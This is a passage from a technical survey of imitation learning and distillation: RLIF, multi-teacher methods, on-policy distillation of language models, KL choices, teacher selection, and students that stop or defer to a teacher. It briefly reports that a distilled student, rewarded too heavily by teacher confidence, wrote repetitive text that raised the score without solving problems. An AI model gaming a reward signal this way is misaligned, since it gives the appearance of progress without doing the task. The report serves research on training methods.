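A person who can't perform a task well may still notice when it is going wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) relies on this. A person watches the student and interrupts when it does something bad. The action just before an interruption gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to avoid interruptions. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, RLIF teaches the car to avoid getting into that position, whereas DAgger teaches it to slam on the brakes.

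The analysis separates the teacher's own policy from a reference policy, whose values the teacher uses to judge the student. The student's return is at least

max[ J(teacher), J(reference) ] − δε / (1 − γ)

Here an interruption requires the student's action to be worse than the teacher's by at least δ, according to the reference's values. ε is the larger of the student's rates of disagreement with the teacher and with the reference. Suppose the teacher earns 40, the reference earns 95, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The analysis then guarantees that RLIF's student earns at least 90, but guarantees only 35 for DAgger's student.

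The theorem assumes that the teacher interrupts bad actions more than half the time, that neither the teacher's nor the reference's behaviour would cause more interruptions than necessary, and that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the fewest interruptions.

In one simulation, a one-legged robot learned to hop from a teacher that scored about 15 on a scale where 100 is good performance. DAgger's student scored 19.5 and RLIF's scored 108. However, a value function decided when to interrupt, so the interruptions carried much information about the task. With interruptions at random times, RLIF's average score fell to 75 and varied widely between runs. Less accurate value functions also produced worse students. Tests with a human operator are more convincing. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, a robot arm learned to insert a tightly fitting peg every time.

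For language models, *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes another way for a student to outperform its teacher, called reward extrapolation. It compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its reinforcement learning, and trains the student to go further in the direction the teacher changed. Suppose that, in a choice between two tokens, the reference gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8. Scaling the change in log-odds by 1.25 makes the student's target about 0.85. On average across maths and programming tests, the resulting students did better than those trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. But the method assumes that the teacher's training moved it in the right direction, and it would also exaggerate any bad habit the teacher picked up during that training.

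### Several teachers

With several teachers, copying the one with the highest measured return can earn less than switching between them. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives an example in which one teacher always goes left, the other always goes right, and each earns ½. Switching between them once earns ¾, and switching twice earns 1.

Another proposed baseline is the highest value that any teacher has in each state. Suppose half of all deliveries start in the city and half on the motorway. One teacher earns 90 in the city and 50 on the motorway, and the other earns 50 in the city and 90 on the motorway. Each teacher averages 70, but the baseline is 90 in both places.

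Their algorithm, MAMBA, learns the teachers' values much as AggreVaTe does, except that a randomly chosen teacher finishes each episode. For the best student over N rounds, the guarantee is

J(student) ≥ baseline + Δ − ε_Π − (bias + √(variance / N))

up to constants on the last two terms. Δ is the improvement available from looking one step beyond the baseline, and ε_Π is what the student loses because its policy class is limited. The bias comes from errors in the estimated values.

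The baseline enters the bound only at the starting state, where it equals the value of the best single teacher. In the left–right example that value is still ½, so any guaranteed gain from switching has to come from Δ. The theorem shows that Δ is never negative but gives no positive lower bound on it. MAMBA also needs rewards, and its teachers must be able to take over in the middle of an episode, though it doesn't need to see their actions.

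In experiments, adding strictly weaker teachers helped the student learn faster, but less so on the harder tasks, where MAMBA had to estimate more value functions from the same number of episodes. If every teacher is poor, the baseline is poor too. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) extends the set of teachers so that the student can keep improving in that case.

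Developers of language models often have specialist teachers for different subjects but no reward that covers all of them. Researchers disagree about how much harm conflicts between the teachers do. *Open-MOPD* (2026) had teachers for maths, programming and instruction following score the same student tokens. They disagreed strongly on 3.9% of tokens in instruction-following tasks and 0.31% in maths, which is probably too few to be the main problem. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) treats conflicting updates as a central challenge. Both may be right, because even when teachers agree about each token, training on medicine and on programming can change the student's shared parameters in conflicting ways.

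When the data has no subject labels, it is also hard to know which teacher to trust. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates each teacher's reliability token by token. On two training sets, this method closed 91.5% and 98.0% of the gap between the untrained student and a system that always consults the right specialist. The best earlier method without labels closed about 54%.

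### A teacher that can't continue from the student's mistakes

A small u requires a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes. With text, a perfect teacher with enough room could always recover by writing that the working so far is wrong and starting again, so u would be close to 0. Actual teachers are much worse at recovering.

In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (May 2026), Liu, Lou and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solving competition maths problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

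The training signal weakens when the teacher is less confident. In on-policy distillation, each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher spreads its probability evenly over many tokens, its term is nearly the same for each of them. The score then depends mostly on the student's probabilities, and training reinforces what the student already does. Distillation also made the decline start slightly earlier, at about 7,040 tokens instead of 7,430.

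Where the student is unsure of its next token, their remedy, Lookahead Group Reward, compares its eight most likely tokens and rewards those after which the teacher is more confident. Average accuracy on six maths and programming tests rose from 31.6% to 33.2% for the small student, and from 45.8% to 48.4% for a student with 7 billion parameters. On one competition, the small student gained 4.9 points when responses could run to 39,000 tokens but lost 5.4 when the limit was 3,000. A version of the larger student trained by reinforcement learning with a direct reward for correct answers did better, averaging 50.2%. The teacher's confidence is also an imperfect measure of correctness. When the researchers gave it too much weight, the student wrote repetitive text that made the teacher confident without solving the problem.

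Two later papers give figures for the takeover test. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of 32 points when a teacher took over halfway through a student's response, while *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average drop of only 4 points.

| Teacher | Alone | From the student's text | From the student's text, after retraining |
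|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | 61.0% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 46.6% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (Ma and colleagues) | 57.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |

The first two rows are for takeovers at the halfway point, and the third is an average over takeovers at four points between 20% and 80% of the way through.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the takeover test measures the teacher's value V in the student's states. By the performance difference lemma, the drop is roughly the total loss from the student's tokens up to that point. The student in the first row solves 12.5% of the problems alone, about 48 percentage points below its teacher, and about 32 of those points are lost by the halfway mark. That student was a base model without further training, which may explain why its text was so hard to continue.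 Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the teachers continued their own half-finished responses, so part of the drop may come from having to continue any long text.

Both papers propose retraining the teacher before distillation. The teacher continues unfinished student responses and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. This trains a different skill from solving problems alone. When Ma and colleagues trained their teacher on complete problems, its accuracy when working alone rose by 3.8 points, but its accuracy when continuing the student's text rose by only 0.5. Retraining on student text can also make a teacher worse at working alone, as it did for Qwen3-4B, which lost 6.6 points.

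The retrained teachers produced better students. In Zhang and colleagues' first pairing, the student's accuracy rose from 31.5% with the original teacher to 35.3% with the retrained one. In their second, distillation from the original teacher gained only 0.6 points over no distillation, while distillation from the retrained teacher gained 3.7. Ma and colleagues report a rise from 39.4% with a teacher trained on complete problems to 41.3% with the retrained teacher.

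A less demanding remedy is to ignore the teacher where it is unreliable. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that teachers got much worse as they went further into incorrect student responses. The paper's method trains the student on the whole response if its answer is right, and only on the first part if the answer is wrong. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other remedies, including having the teacher rewrite the student's response or write some of its tokens.

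### Checking the teacher before using its labels

A developer can run the takeover test before training. The student begins a set of episodes, the teacher takes over at several depths, and the developer records the returns. With 400 takeovers at one depth and a reward of 0 or 1, the measured average is within about 5 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. To interpret the result, the developer can compare it with the returns when the teacher continues its own episodes from the same depth, and when the student finishes from the same states.

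| Result from the student's states | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher does about as well as from the start | It can recover | Use its labels |
| Teacher does worse than from the start, and equally badly from its own states | Late states are hard or long | Check the length limit before blaming the student |
| Teacher does much worse than from its own states | The student's mistakes mislead it | Retrain the teacher on such states, or drop late labels |
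| Teacher does no better than the student | Its labels there may be worthless | Train on outcomes instead |

A good takeover return doesn't show that each label is right. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the test checks only final answers, whereas distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every token. A second check compares labels with outcomes. In a simulator, the developer can return to a state where the teacher and student disagree, try the teacher's action in some runs and the student's in others, and let the student finish every run. If the teacher's action doesn't raise the return, copying it won't help this student, even if that action would be right for the teacher.

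For text, the developer can collect pairs of student answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and check which answer gets the higher average score per token from the teacher. If the teacher scores the right answer higher in only about half the pairs, its scores provide no useful information about correctness.

The developer should also count the problems that the student solves and the teacher doesn't. On these problems, *DuoOPD* (2026) gives every token of the student's successful response the same positive weight, so the failing teacher can't mark down parts of a correct solution. When only the teacher succeeds, the method shows the teacher its own correct solution before the teacher scores the student's response, so the student's errors are less likely to mislead it.

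## Distilling language models on their own outputs

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's central idea to text. The student model generates text, and the teacher model evaluates it. In the version Thinking Machines Lab describes, each round has four steps.

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher processes each response once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
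3. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The next round starts with new responses.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −1.61. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the score is 1.10.

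The training states are the student's own, as in DAgger without mixing, but most of the rest differs.

| | DAgger | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The teacher's action | The teacher's probability for the student's token, or for every possible token |
| Data in each round | Everything so far | Usually only the latest responses |
| Update | Full retraining | A small step |
| Loss | Disagreement, or a smooth substitute | A divergence, often reverse KL |

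DAgger's theorem therefore doesn't carry over directly, because small steps on the latest batch don't guarantee low regret for a neural network.

Thinking Machines Lab scores each token without regard to the tokens after it. In one of its examples, the question is how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and gave a wrong number. Tokens that began misleading phrases got the heaviest penalties. The wrong answer got no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

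A score for the student's own token also leaves out what the student should have written instead. Suppose the next word can be "add", "subtract" or "factor". The student gives these probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the teacher gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. If the student writes "add", the score is −1.79 and "add" becomes less likely. But as Song and Zheng explain, the update raises the other words' logits (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities) in proportion to the student's current probabilities. The logit of "subtract" therefore rises 39 times as much as that of "factor", although the teacher gives "factor" a much higher probability. The logit of "factor" rises sharply only when the student happens to write "factor", about once in a hundred attempts.

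Song and Zheng trace the method to two 2023 papers, GKD and MiniLLM. GKD lets the developer choose what share of the responses the student writes and which divergence to minimise. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over whole responses, so its updates also reflect how a token changes the text that follows.

### Forward and reverse KL

A KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, and the result depends on which of them supplies the average:

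forward KL = sum over a of p_T(a) × log [ p_T(a) / p_S(a) ]

reverse KL = sum over a of p_S(a) × log [ p_S(a) / p_T(a) ]

Here p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action a. Forward KL, which log-loss cloning minimises, is large when the student rarely does something the teacher often does. Reverse KL is large when the student often does something the teacher almost never does. It equals minus the average of the token scores above, taken over the student's own tokens.

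Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher, so the choice between them matters most when the student can't match it. Suppose a teacher swerves left or right around an obstacle with equal probability and almost never drives straight into it. If the student can represent only policies with a single peak, it can't make going straight less likely than both swerving left and swerving right.

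| | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.995% | 0.01% | 49.995% | 0 | 0 |
| Student with the lowest forward KL | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.35 | 1.78 |
| Student with the lowest reverse KL | 97.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.46 | 0.67 |

A student trained to minimise forward KL spreads over both peaks and hits the obstacle a quarter of the time, while one trained to minimise reverse KL picks one side and hits it 1.4% of the time. Reverse KL is safer here because the action between the peaks is bad, but it makes the student's behaviour less varied. The reverse-KL student almost never swerves right, which would matter if something sometimes blocked the left side.

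The reverse KL for a whole response is the sum of the token-level values along the student's text, averaged over the student's responses. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between the student's and teacher's response distributions to √(reverse KL / 2). If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reverse KL of 0.02 per response therefore keeps the student's return within 0.1 of the teacher's. But an average of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible difference in return. For responses of that length, the bound is informative only if the average is below 0.002 per token.

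### The 2025 cost and accuracy figures

Thinking Machines Lab tested the method in October 2025 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, first trained on another model's responses to 400,000 prompts and reached 60%. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from the earlier training, the researchers estimated that cloning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

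| From 60% to 70% | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|
| More cloning (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The saving is about ninefold if the cloning data already exists and about thirtyfold if the teacher still has to generate it. Both figures depend on the extrapolation. The Qwen3 developers had reported that, starting from 55.0% on the same competition, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

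These results are less informative about weak students than they appear, because the teacher was the same size as the student. The table counts operations for a teacher with 32 billion parameters, but the run used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better as a teacher. The student's network could therefore represent the teacher. The experiment is good evidence that on-policy distillation takes little compute when this condition, called realizability, holds.

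### Guarantees by data source and feedback

In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu and colleagues drop the realizability assumption and ask how close the learned student can get to the best student in its class. They vary which model generates the training responses and how much feedback the teacher provides. Full feedback includes the teacher's probability for every possible token at each position, while single-token feedback includes only its probability for the token in the response.

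The results assume that the teacher covers the student's behaviour. In the simplest version, no student in the class makes any response more than e^B times as likely as the teacher does. For B = 10, that limit is about 22,000 times. B can grow with the length of the response. If a student can make every token 1% more likely than the teacher does, B is about 10 for a response of 1,000 tokens.

The bound has the same two terms as before, one for the best student's error and one for limited data. Leaving out constants, the multipliers are:

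| Who writes | Feedback | Multiplier on the best student's error | Multiplier on log(\|Π\|/δ) / n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Full | B | B |
| Teacher | Full | B | B |
| Teacher | Single token | B | B |
| Student | Single token | Not established | At least B × m / (1 + log m) |

Here m is the smallest of the vocabulary size, the number of policies in the class and e^B. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a million policies and B = 10, m is about 22,000. A student that learns from its own responses with single-token feedback may then need about 2,000 times as many responses as it would with full feedback, even if it can match the teacher exactly.

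To see why, suppose the teacher strongly prefers one of 1,000 possible openings. A single response from the teacher will probably reveal it. A student that learns only the teacher's probabilities for openings it has tried needs about 500 attempts on average to find it.

The table also shows that, in the worst case, the teacher's responses are just as good as the student's for reducing reverse KL. This weakens a common argument for on-policy distillation, that the student has to write the responses because reverse KL averages over them. A student close to the teacher writes similar responses, and if a student is far from the teacher, the difference usually appears on the teacher's responses too. The covering assumption rules out students that often write things the teacher essentially never would.

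These guarantees don't hold for common training losses. Liu and colleagues prove that DAgger-style training, which fits each new student to the teacher's labels on text that earlier students wrote, can get stuck with a bad student when the loss is forward KL, reverse KL or any of several mixtures of the two.

For example, suppose the teacher opens 99.9% of its solutions with algebra and 0.1% with geometry. The policy class contains two students. The algebra student chooses openings in the same proportions as the teacher but writes nonsense after a geometric opening, where its reverse KL is 20. The geometry student always opens with geometry and then copies the teacher perfectly.

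| | Error on its own responses | Error on the geometry student's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra student | 0.02 | 20 |
| Geometry student | 6.9 | 6.9 |

If training starts with the geometry student, every response opens with geometry. The algebra student looks worse on those responses, so training never samples responses from it.

Liu and colleagues make two corrections. They weight the loss at each token by how likely the candidate was to reach that point, relative to the student that wrote the text, and cap the weight at 1. They also cap the total loss per response at 1. With both corrections, on the geometry student's responses, the algebra student's error is 0.001 and the geometry student's is 1. For responses the teacher writes, capping the total loss is enough. Without that cap, the multiplier on the best student's error can be of order B² instead of B, ignoring logarithmic factors.

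The algorithm for student-written responses keeps a weight for every policy in the class, so it can't train a neural network in its current form. A version for the Hellinger distance has constant multipliers. It compares whole policies, so it avoids the barrier for learners that settle one decision at a time.

### What the two methods aim for

With one teacher and a student that can match it, cloning and on-policy distillation have the same target. Di and colleagues show that the targets differ when a student learns from several teachers. Minimising the average forward KL gives a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, while the average reverse KL gives a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. The targets also differ with a single teacher if training keeps the student close to its starting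 point, because the original student then acts as a second teacher.

Suppose there are ten possible responses, and an expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. Another teacher, with weight 0.1, gives all ten equal probability. The forward target then gives the correct response 90.1%, while the reverse target, a geometric mean, preserves more of the expert's confidence and gives it 98.0%. But if the other teacher gives the correct response a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, the reverse target falls to 38%, while the forward target stays at 89.1%. The probability of a whole response can be this small because it is a product over all its tokens.

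Length can also reverse the expert's preference. In another of their examples, the expert chooses the correct first token 99% of the time and continues confidently after it. After the wrong first token, it gives the two possible tokens equal probability at every position. The other teacher always gives both tokens equal probability.

| Length of response | Correct first token, forward target | Correct first token, reverse target |
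|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| 40 tokens | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| 100 tokens | 94.1% | 11.4% |

Raising probabilities to the power 0.9 increases small ones proportionally more than large ones. The wrong opening has very many improbable continuations, and over 100 tokens their combined increase outweighs the higher probability the expert assigns to the correct opening.

Di and colleagues suggest that these effects may explain why, in on-policy distillation, students forget less of what they knew and training becomes unstable on long responses. The targets assume a student that can represent any distribution, so limited capacity could add to these effects or change them.

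### Teachers that are too strong

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's loss depends on its teacher. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. For a model that learns directly from text, without a teacher, they use the formula

loss = E + (a/N^α + b/D^β)^γ

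N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to their results. No model can remove E. The term with N shrinks only if the model grows, and the term with D shrinks only if the model is trained on more text, so they roughly correspond to misspecification error and finite-sample error, respectively.

In distillation, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. As the teacher improved, the student improved up to a point and then got worse, a pattern researchers call the capacity gap. The KL divergence between teacher and student also grew as the teacher improved, which suggests that better teachers were harder to model. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to the student's overall capacity to learn, which includes both its size and how well training can optimise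 it.

They also found that distillation can't produce a lower loss than direct training when both have enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient on a limited budget if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student should train the student directly.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier geometrically and finds that the student learns only the part of its difference from the teacher that the data reveals and the student can represent.

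These students learned from fixed text. When the student writes the responses, a stronger teacher may not help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters with each of two teachers. The student closed more than 80% of the gap in accuracy when the teacher was a copy of itself that had gone through further reinforcement learning. It did not improve with a teacher from the same family that had 7 billion parameters, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the copy.

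The researchers then used the improved copy as the student. Although the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly higher than this student, distillation lowered the student's accuracy to roughly what it had been before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect.

A 7-billion-parameter teacher with further reinforcement learning did help the original student, so size alone wasn't the obstacle. Li and colleagues conclude that a useful teacher needs abilities the student hasn't seen in training and a way of reasoning compatible with the student's. They measure compatibility by the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely tokens at each position. This overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful run and stayed flat in the failing one.

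The failing teacher still gave a correct response a higher average score than a wrong one about 75% of the time, against 73% for the successful teacher. Comparing a teacher's scores on right and wrong answers can therefore rule out an uninformative teacher, but can't confirm a useful one. Li and colleagues suspect that the failing teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancelled out, though they haven't tested this.

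In the same study, feedback on a single token worked about as well as feedback on the student's 16 or 64 most likely tokens. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Liu and colleagues, because the teacher was a further-trained copy of the student. The tokens that appeared on both models' lists of most likely tokens held 97% to 99% of the probability, so the teacher's top choice was rarely a token the student never sampled.

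In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve problems with a Python interpreter. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, a student with 0.6 billion parameters had lower average accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. A mistaken tool call puts a wrong result into the text, and the student's later steps build on it in states where the teacher's labels are less reliable.

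The method measures how much the student and teacher differ at each step, averaged over the tokens in that step, and gives less weight to steps where they differ more. A step where they differ four times as much as in the first step gets a weight of one quarter. The method also adds a reward for correct final answers. With this method, the 14-billion-parameter teacher produced better students than the 4-billion-parameter one, so at least part of the earlier drop came from how training used the labels.

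With the smaller teacher, the method raised the 0.6-billion-parameter student's average from 20.0% to 24.2%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 36.3% to 43.0%. The larger student reached 40.8% without the reward, so about two thirds of its gain came from the weighting.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the best teacher depends on the student's size. It compared teachers by the direction of the training updates they produced, rather than by final accuracy. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the best-aligned updates came from the student's own model with a correct demonstration in its prompt. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, on one of two benchmarks, they came from a separate 8-billion-parameter model.

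### Predicting which teacher will help

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what a useful teacher passes on. They trained students on 7,000 problems that two candidate teachers had both solved, and separately on 7,000 that both had failed. The choice of problems made little difference. One student gained 13.4 points from its better teacher when trained on the solved problems and 13.7 when trained on the failed ones, so the gain didn't depend on the teacher knowing the answers.

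Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open. They measure this by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. To test this, they rescaled one model's probabilities at every position to match another model's entropy, without changing how it ranked the tokens. A student gained 2.2 points when it learned from its own rankings with a good teacher's entropy, compared with 4.8 when it learned from the good teacher itself.

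They then tried to predict the gain before training, using the correlation between the student's and teacher's entropies along the student's responses. A lower correlation predicted a larger gain, because the student had more to learn. The table shows how well each measure ranked ten student-teacher pairs, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking and 0 meaning no relation.

| Measured before training | Rank correlation with the gain |
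|---|---|
| Difference in entropy pattern | 0.98 |
| Lack of overlap in likely tokens | 0.49 |
| Teacher's accuracy | −0.01 |
| Teacher's size | −0.61 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter student gained 8.1 and 11.0 points from two teachers of its own size, and between 0.2 and 3.5 points from three teachers with 7 billion parameters.

There are only ten pairs, and all the tests used mathematics and small models. The link between low correlation and larger gains must also have a limit, since a teacher that produced noise would have a correlation near zero but teach the student nothing. One successful pair started with a correlation of 0.85, so even useful teachers may closely resemble their students. Li and colleagues favour a high initial overlap, while the table links gains to a low one. These findings may be compatible because, among teachers that the student can already follow, one that differs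 more has more to teach.

### How evaluation changes the apparent gap

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) argue that some experiments make the capacity gap look more important than it is in practice. They studied students that clone the teacher's correct solutions, including the written-out reasoning.

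In a repeat of an earlier study on five mathematics benchmarks, most students did worse after distillation than before it, so comparing teachers shows only which one did the least damage. The earlier study had also kept only problems that both teachers could solve, which removed the stronger teacher's solutions to problems the weaker one couldn't solve. Some of its students were larger than their teachers.

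Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. When they compared a large teacher with a small one, distillation helped on 11 tasks. Signs of a capacity gap remained on 8 of those, where the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students. When they compared teachers with long and short reasoning, they found signs of a gap on only 2 of 10 tasks. Where the teachers' own accuracy differed greatly, the stronger teacher's students were better than the weaker teacher's or about as good. Most results come from single runs on small test sets, and when the researchers repeated four of the tasks, they found no gap that was consistent across runs.

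The gap is real in some settings, but it is a poor reason to avoid a much stronger teacher when cloning. This argument is weaker for on-policy distillation, because stronger teachers helped in the cloning experiments mainly by supplying more correct solutions, and that advantage disappears when the student writes every response. The missing baseline doesn't explain the on-policy results either, because Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured gains relative to the student's accuracy before training.

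### Choosing a teacher, data source and divergence

To choose a teacher, a developer can first measure the student's accuracy and have it generate roughly a thousand responses for each candidate teacher to score. A good candidate shares most of the student's likely tokens, has had useful training that the student lacks, and is uncertain in different places than the student. A short pilot run with the best two or three candidates is worth the compute, because there is still little evidence that these criteria predict gains.

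Training a student on the teacher's responses before its own is a sensible default. Li and colleagues found that a student that first learned from 200,000 teacher responses was more accurate in the end than one that used on-policy distillation from the start. Using prompts from the teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's output less varied, so the researchers suggest mixing in other prompts.

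Reverse KL suits a student that can't cover everything the teacher does, especially if a compromise between two good answers would be bad. Forward KL is better when variety matters or when the student almost never generates the tokens the teacher rates as likely. With several teachers, the main risk of reverse KL is that one teacher rules out correct answers.

| Choice | Sign that it is failing | What to try |
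|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Overlap stays flat and accuracy doesn't rise | A teacher with further training, even if it is no larger |
| Larger teacher | Accuracy is lower than with a smaller one | Less weight on steps where the models differ most |
| Teacher's responses only | Error is much higher on the student's own text | Responses from the student |
| Student's responses from the start | Overlap begins low and training is unstable | Cloning first |
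| Long student responses | Overlap drops late in training, and entropy rises from the end of responses | A shorter limit |
| Single-token feedback | The student almost never writes the teacher's preferred tokens | The teacher's probabilities for more tokens |
| Reverse KL | The student solves fewer problems when it gets several attempts | Some forward KL, or more varied prompts |
| Forward KL | The student often writes text that the teacher finds very unlikely | Reverse KL |

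A few extreme scores can also dominate an update. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends clipping such scores or compressing them on a logarithmic scale, which adds no computing overhead.

A falling divergence is an unreliable sign of success. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student can move closer to its teacher without getting better at the task. If the divergence keeps falling while accuracy on fresh problems stays at its starting level, the developer should stop the run and change the teacher or the loss.

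## Letting the student stop or call the teacher

A student that can copy its teacher on only part of a task may still be useful if it acts only on that part. For example, a car that drives like its teacher in clear weather but not in fog can pull over or hand control to a human driver when fog arrives.

The performance difference lemma covers this arrangement if the student, the teacher and the gate that switches between them count as one combined policy. The decisions the teacher makes lose nothing, so

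J(teacher) − J(combination) ≤ u × H × (share of decisions where the student acts and disagrees with the teacher)

This can be small even for a student that is far too weak to copy the teacher everywhere. It is hard to find the disagreements without asking the teacher about every state.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a student that moves to an environment where actions have different effects, such as a driver going from dry roads to icy ones. The developer has full recordings of the teacher in the old environment, but recordings from the new one show only the states and not the actions, like dashcam footage without steering data. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, has four steps when the teacher is deterministic.

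1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all the actions in the full recordings.
2. Choose one of them to drive.
3. Use the recordings without actions to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. Drive for as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The teacher's policy survives the first step if the class contains it, but the developer doesn't know which survivor it is. At least one validator therefore has to disagree with the driving policy no later than the teacher would. If the developer draws K validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the challenger disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some way of choosing validators works against every challenger, including the teacher. The number of validators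 doesn't depend on the horizon or the size of the class.

The guarantee is that the student rarely stops in the old environment and, in the new one, loses little compared with the teacher before it stops. With a million policies, a million recordings of each kind and δ = 0.05, 280 validators are enough to limit stopping in the old environment to 0.8% of episodes. The loss in the new environment is then at most about 8% of the maximum possible loss per episode. With the best balance between the two, both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

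The guarantee doesn't generally limit how often the student stops in the new environment. If icy roads look nothing like the full recordings, the student may stop in every episode. Stopping also has to be harmless, which it usually is for a car but not for an aircraft. If the student instead hands control to a deterministic teacher, the same argument applies to the whole episode, because a student that hands over before first disagreeing with the teacher has acted exactly as the teacher would have.

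When the teacher randomises, the student keeps a running total, for each validator, of the differences between their action probabilities, and stops when any total passes a threshold. If the student then hands over to the teacher, the analysis requires up to the order of 1/ε⁵ full recordings for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for a deterministic teacher. At ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 recordings instead of 100, ignoring constants. Goel and colleagues prove that an algorithm that has to return a policy from the class needs at least 1/ε³ recordings, even for a single decision.

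### When every candidate departs from the teacher

If the class doesn't contain the teacher's policy, the first step may leave no candidates. A modified version keeps every policy but penalises disagreement with the full recordings. Its guarantee depends on Δ, the probability that the best student in the class departs from the teacher at any point in an episode, taking the worse of the two environments. With unlimited data, the stopping rate in the old environment and the loss in the new one, as a share of the maximum, are each at most

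(K + 1)Δ + 1/K

on average over the random choice of validators. Using more validators catches more departures, but it also causes more false alarms, because the validators are themselves sometimes wrong. The best K is about 1/√Δ.

| Δ | Validators | Bound on each quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 73% |
| Above 0.17 | Any number | Over 100% (empty) |

A student with an independent 0.1% chance of error at each decision departs from the teacher in 63% of 1,000-decision episodes, so the bound guarantees nothing for it. Δ also includes departures that stopping would prevent. If a student fails only in fog and 30% of drives are foggy, Δ is 0.3 and the bound again guarantees nothing, even though stopping whenever fog appears would avoid every error. Like the misspecification bounds for full copies, this bound suits students that nearly match their teachers.

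Goel and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated spacecraft landing, using a heuristic to choose three validators. The new environment added wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 recordings of each kind and a suitable threshold, the student rarely handed over in the old environment but did so reliably in the new one. Adding more validators soon made little difference.

### Asking when models of the teacher disagree

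A student may also have to learn in an environment that never restarts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study such a student in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The student starts with no data and can ask the teacher at any time. It keeps a set of weighted models of the teacher and does the following at each decision.

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models gain weight if they gave high probability to the teacher's past choices.
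2. Select the top models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
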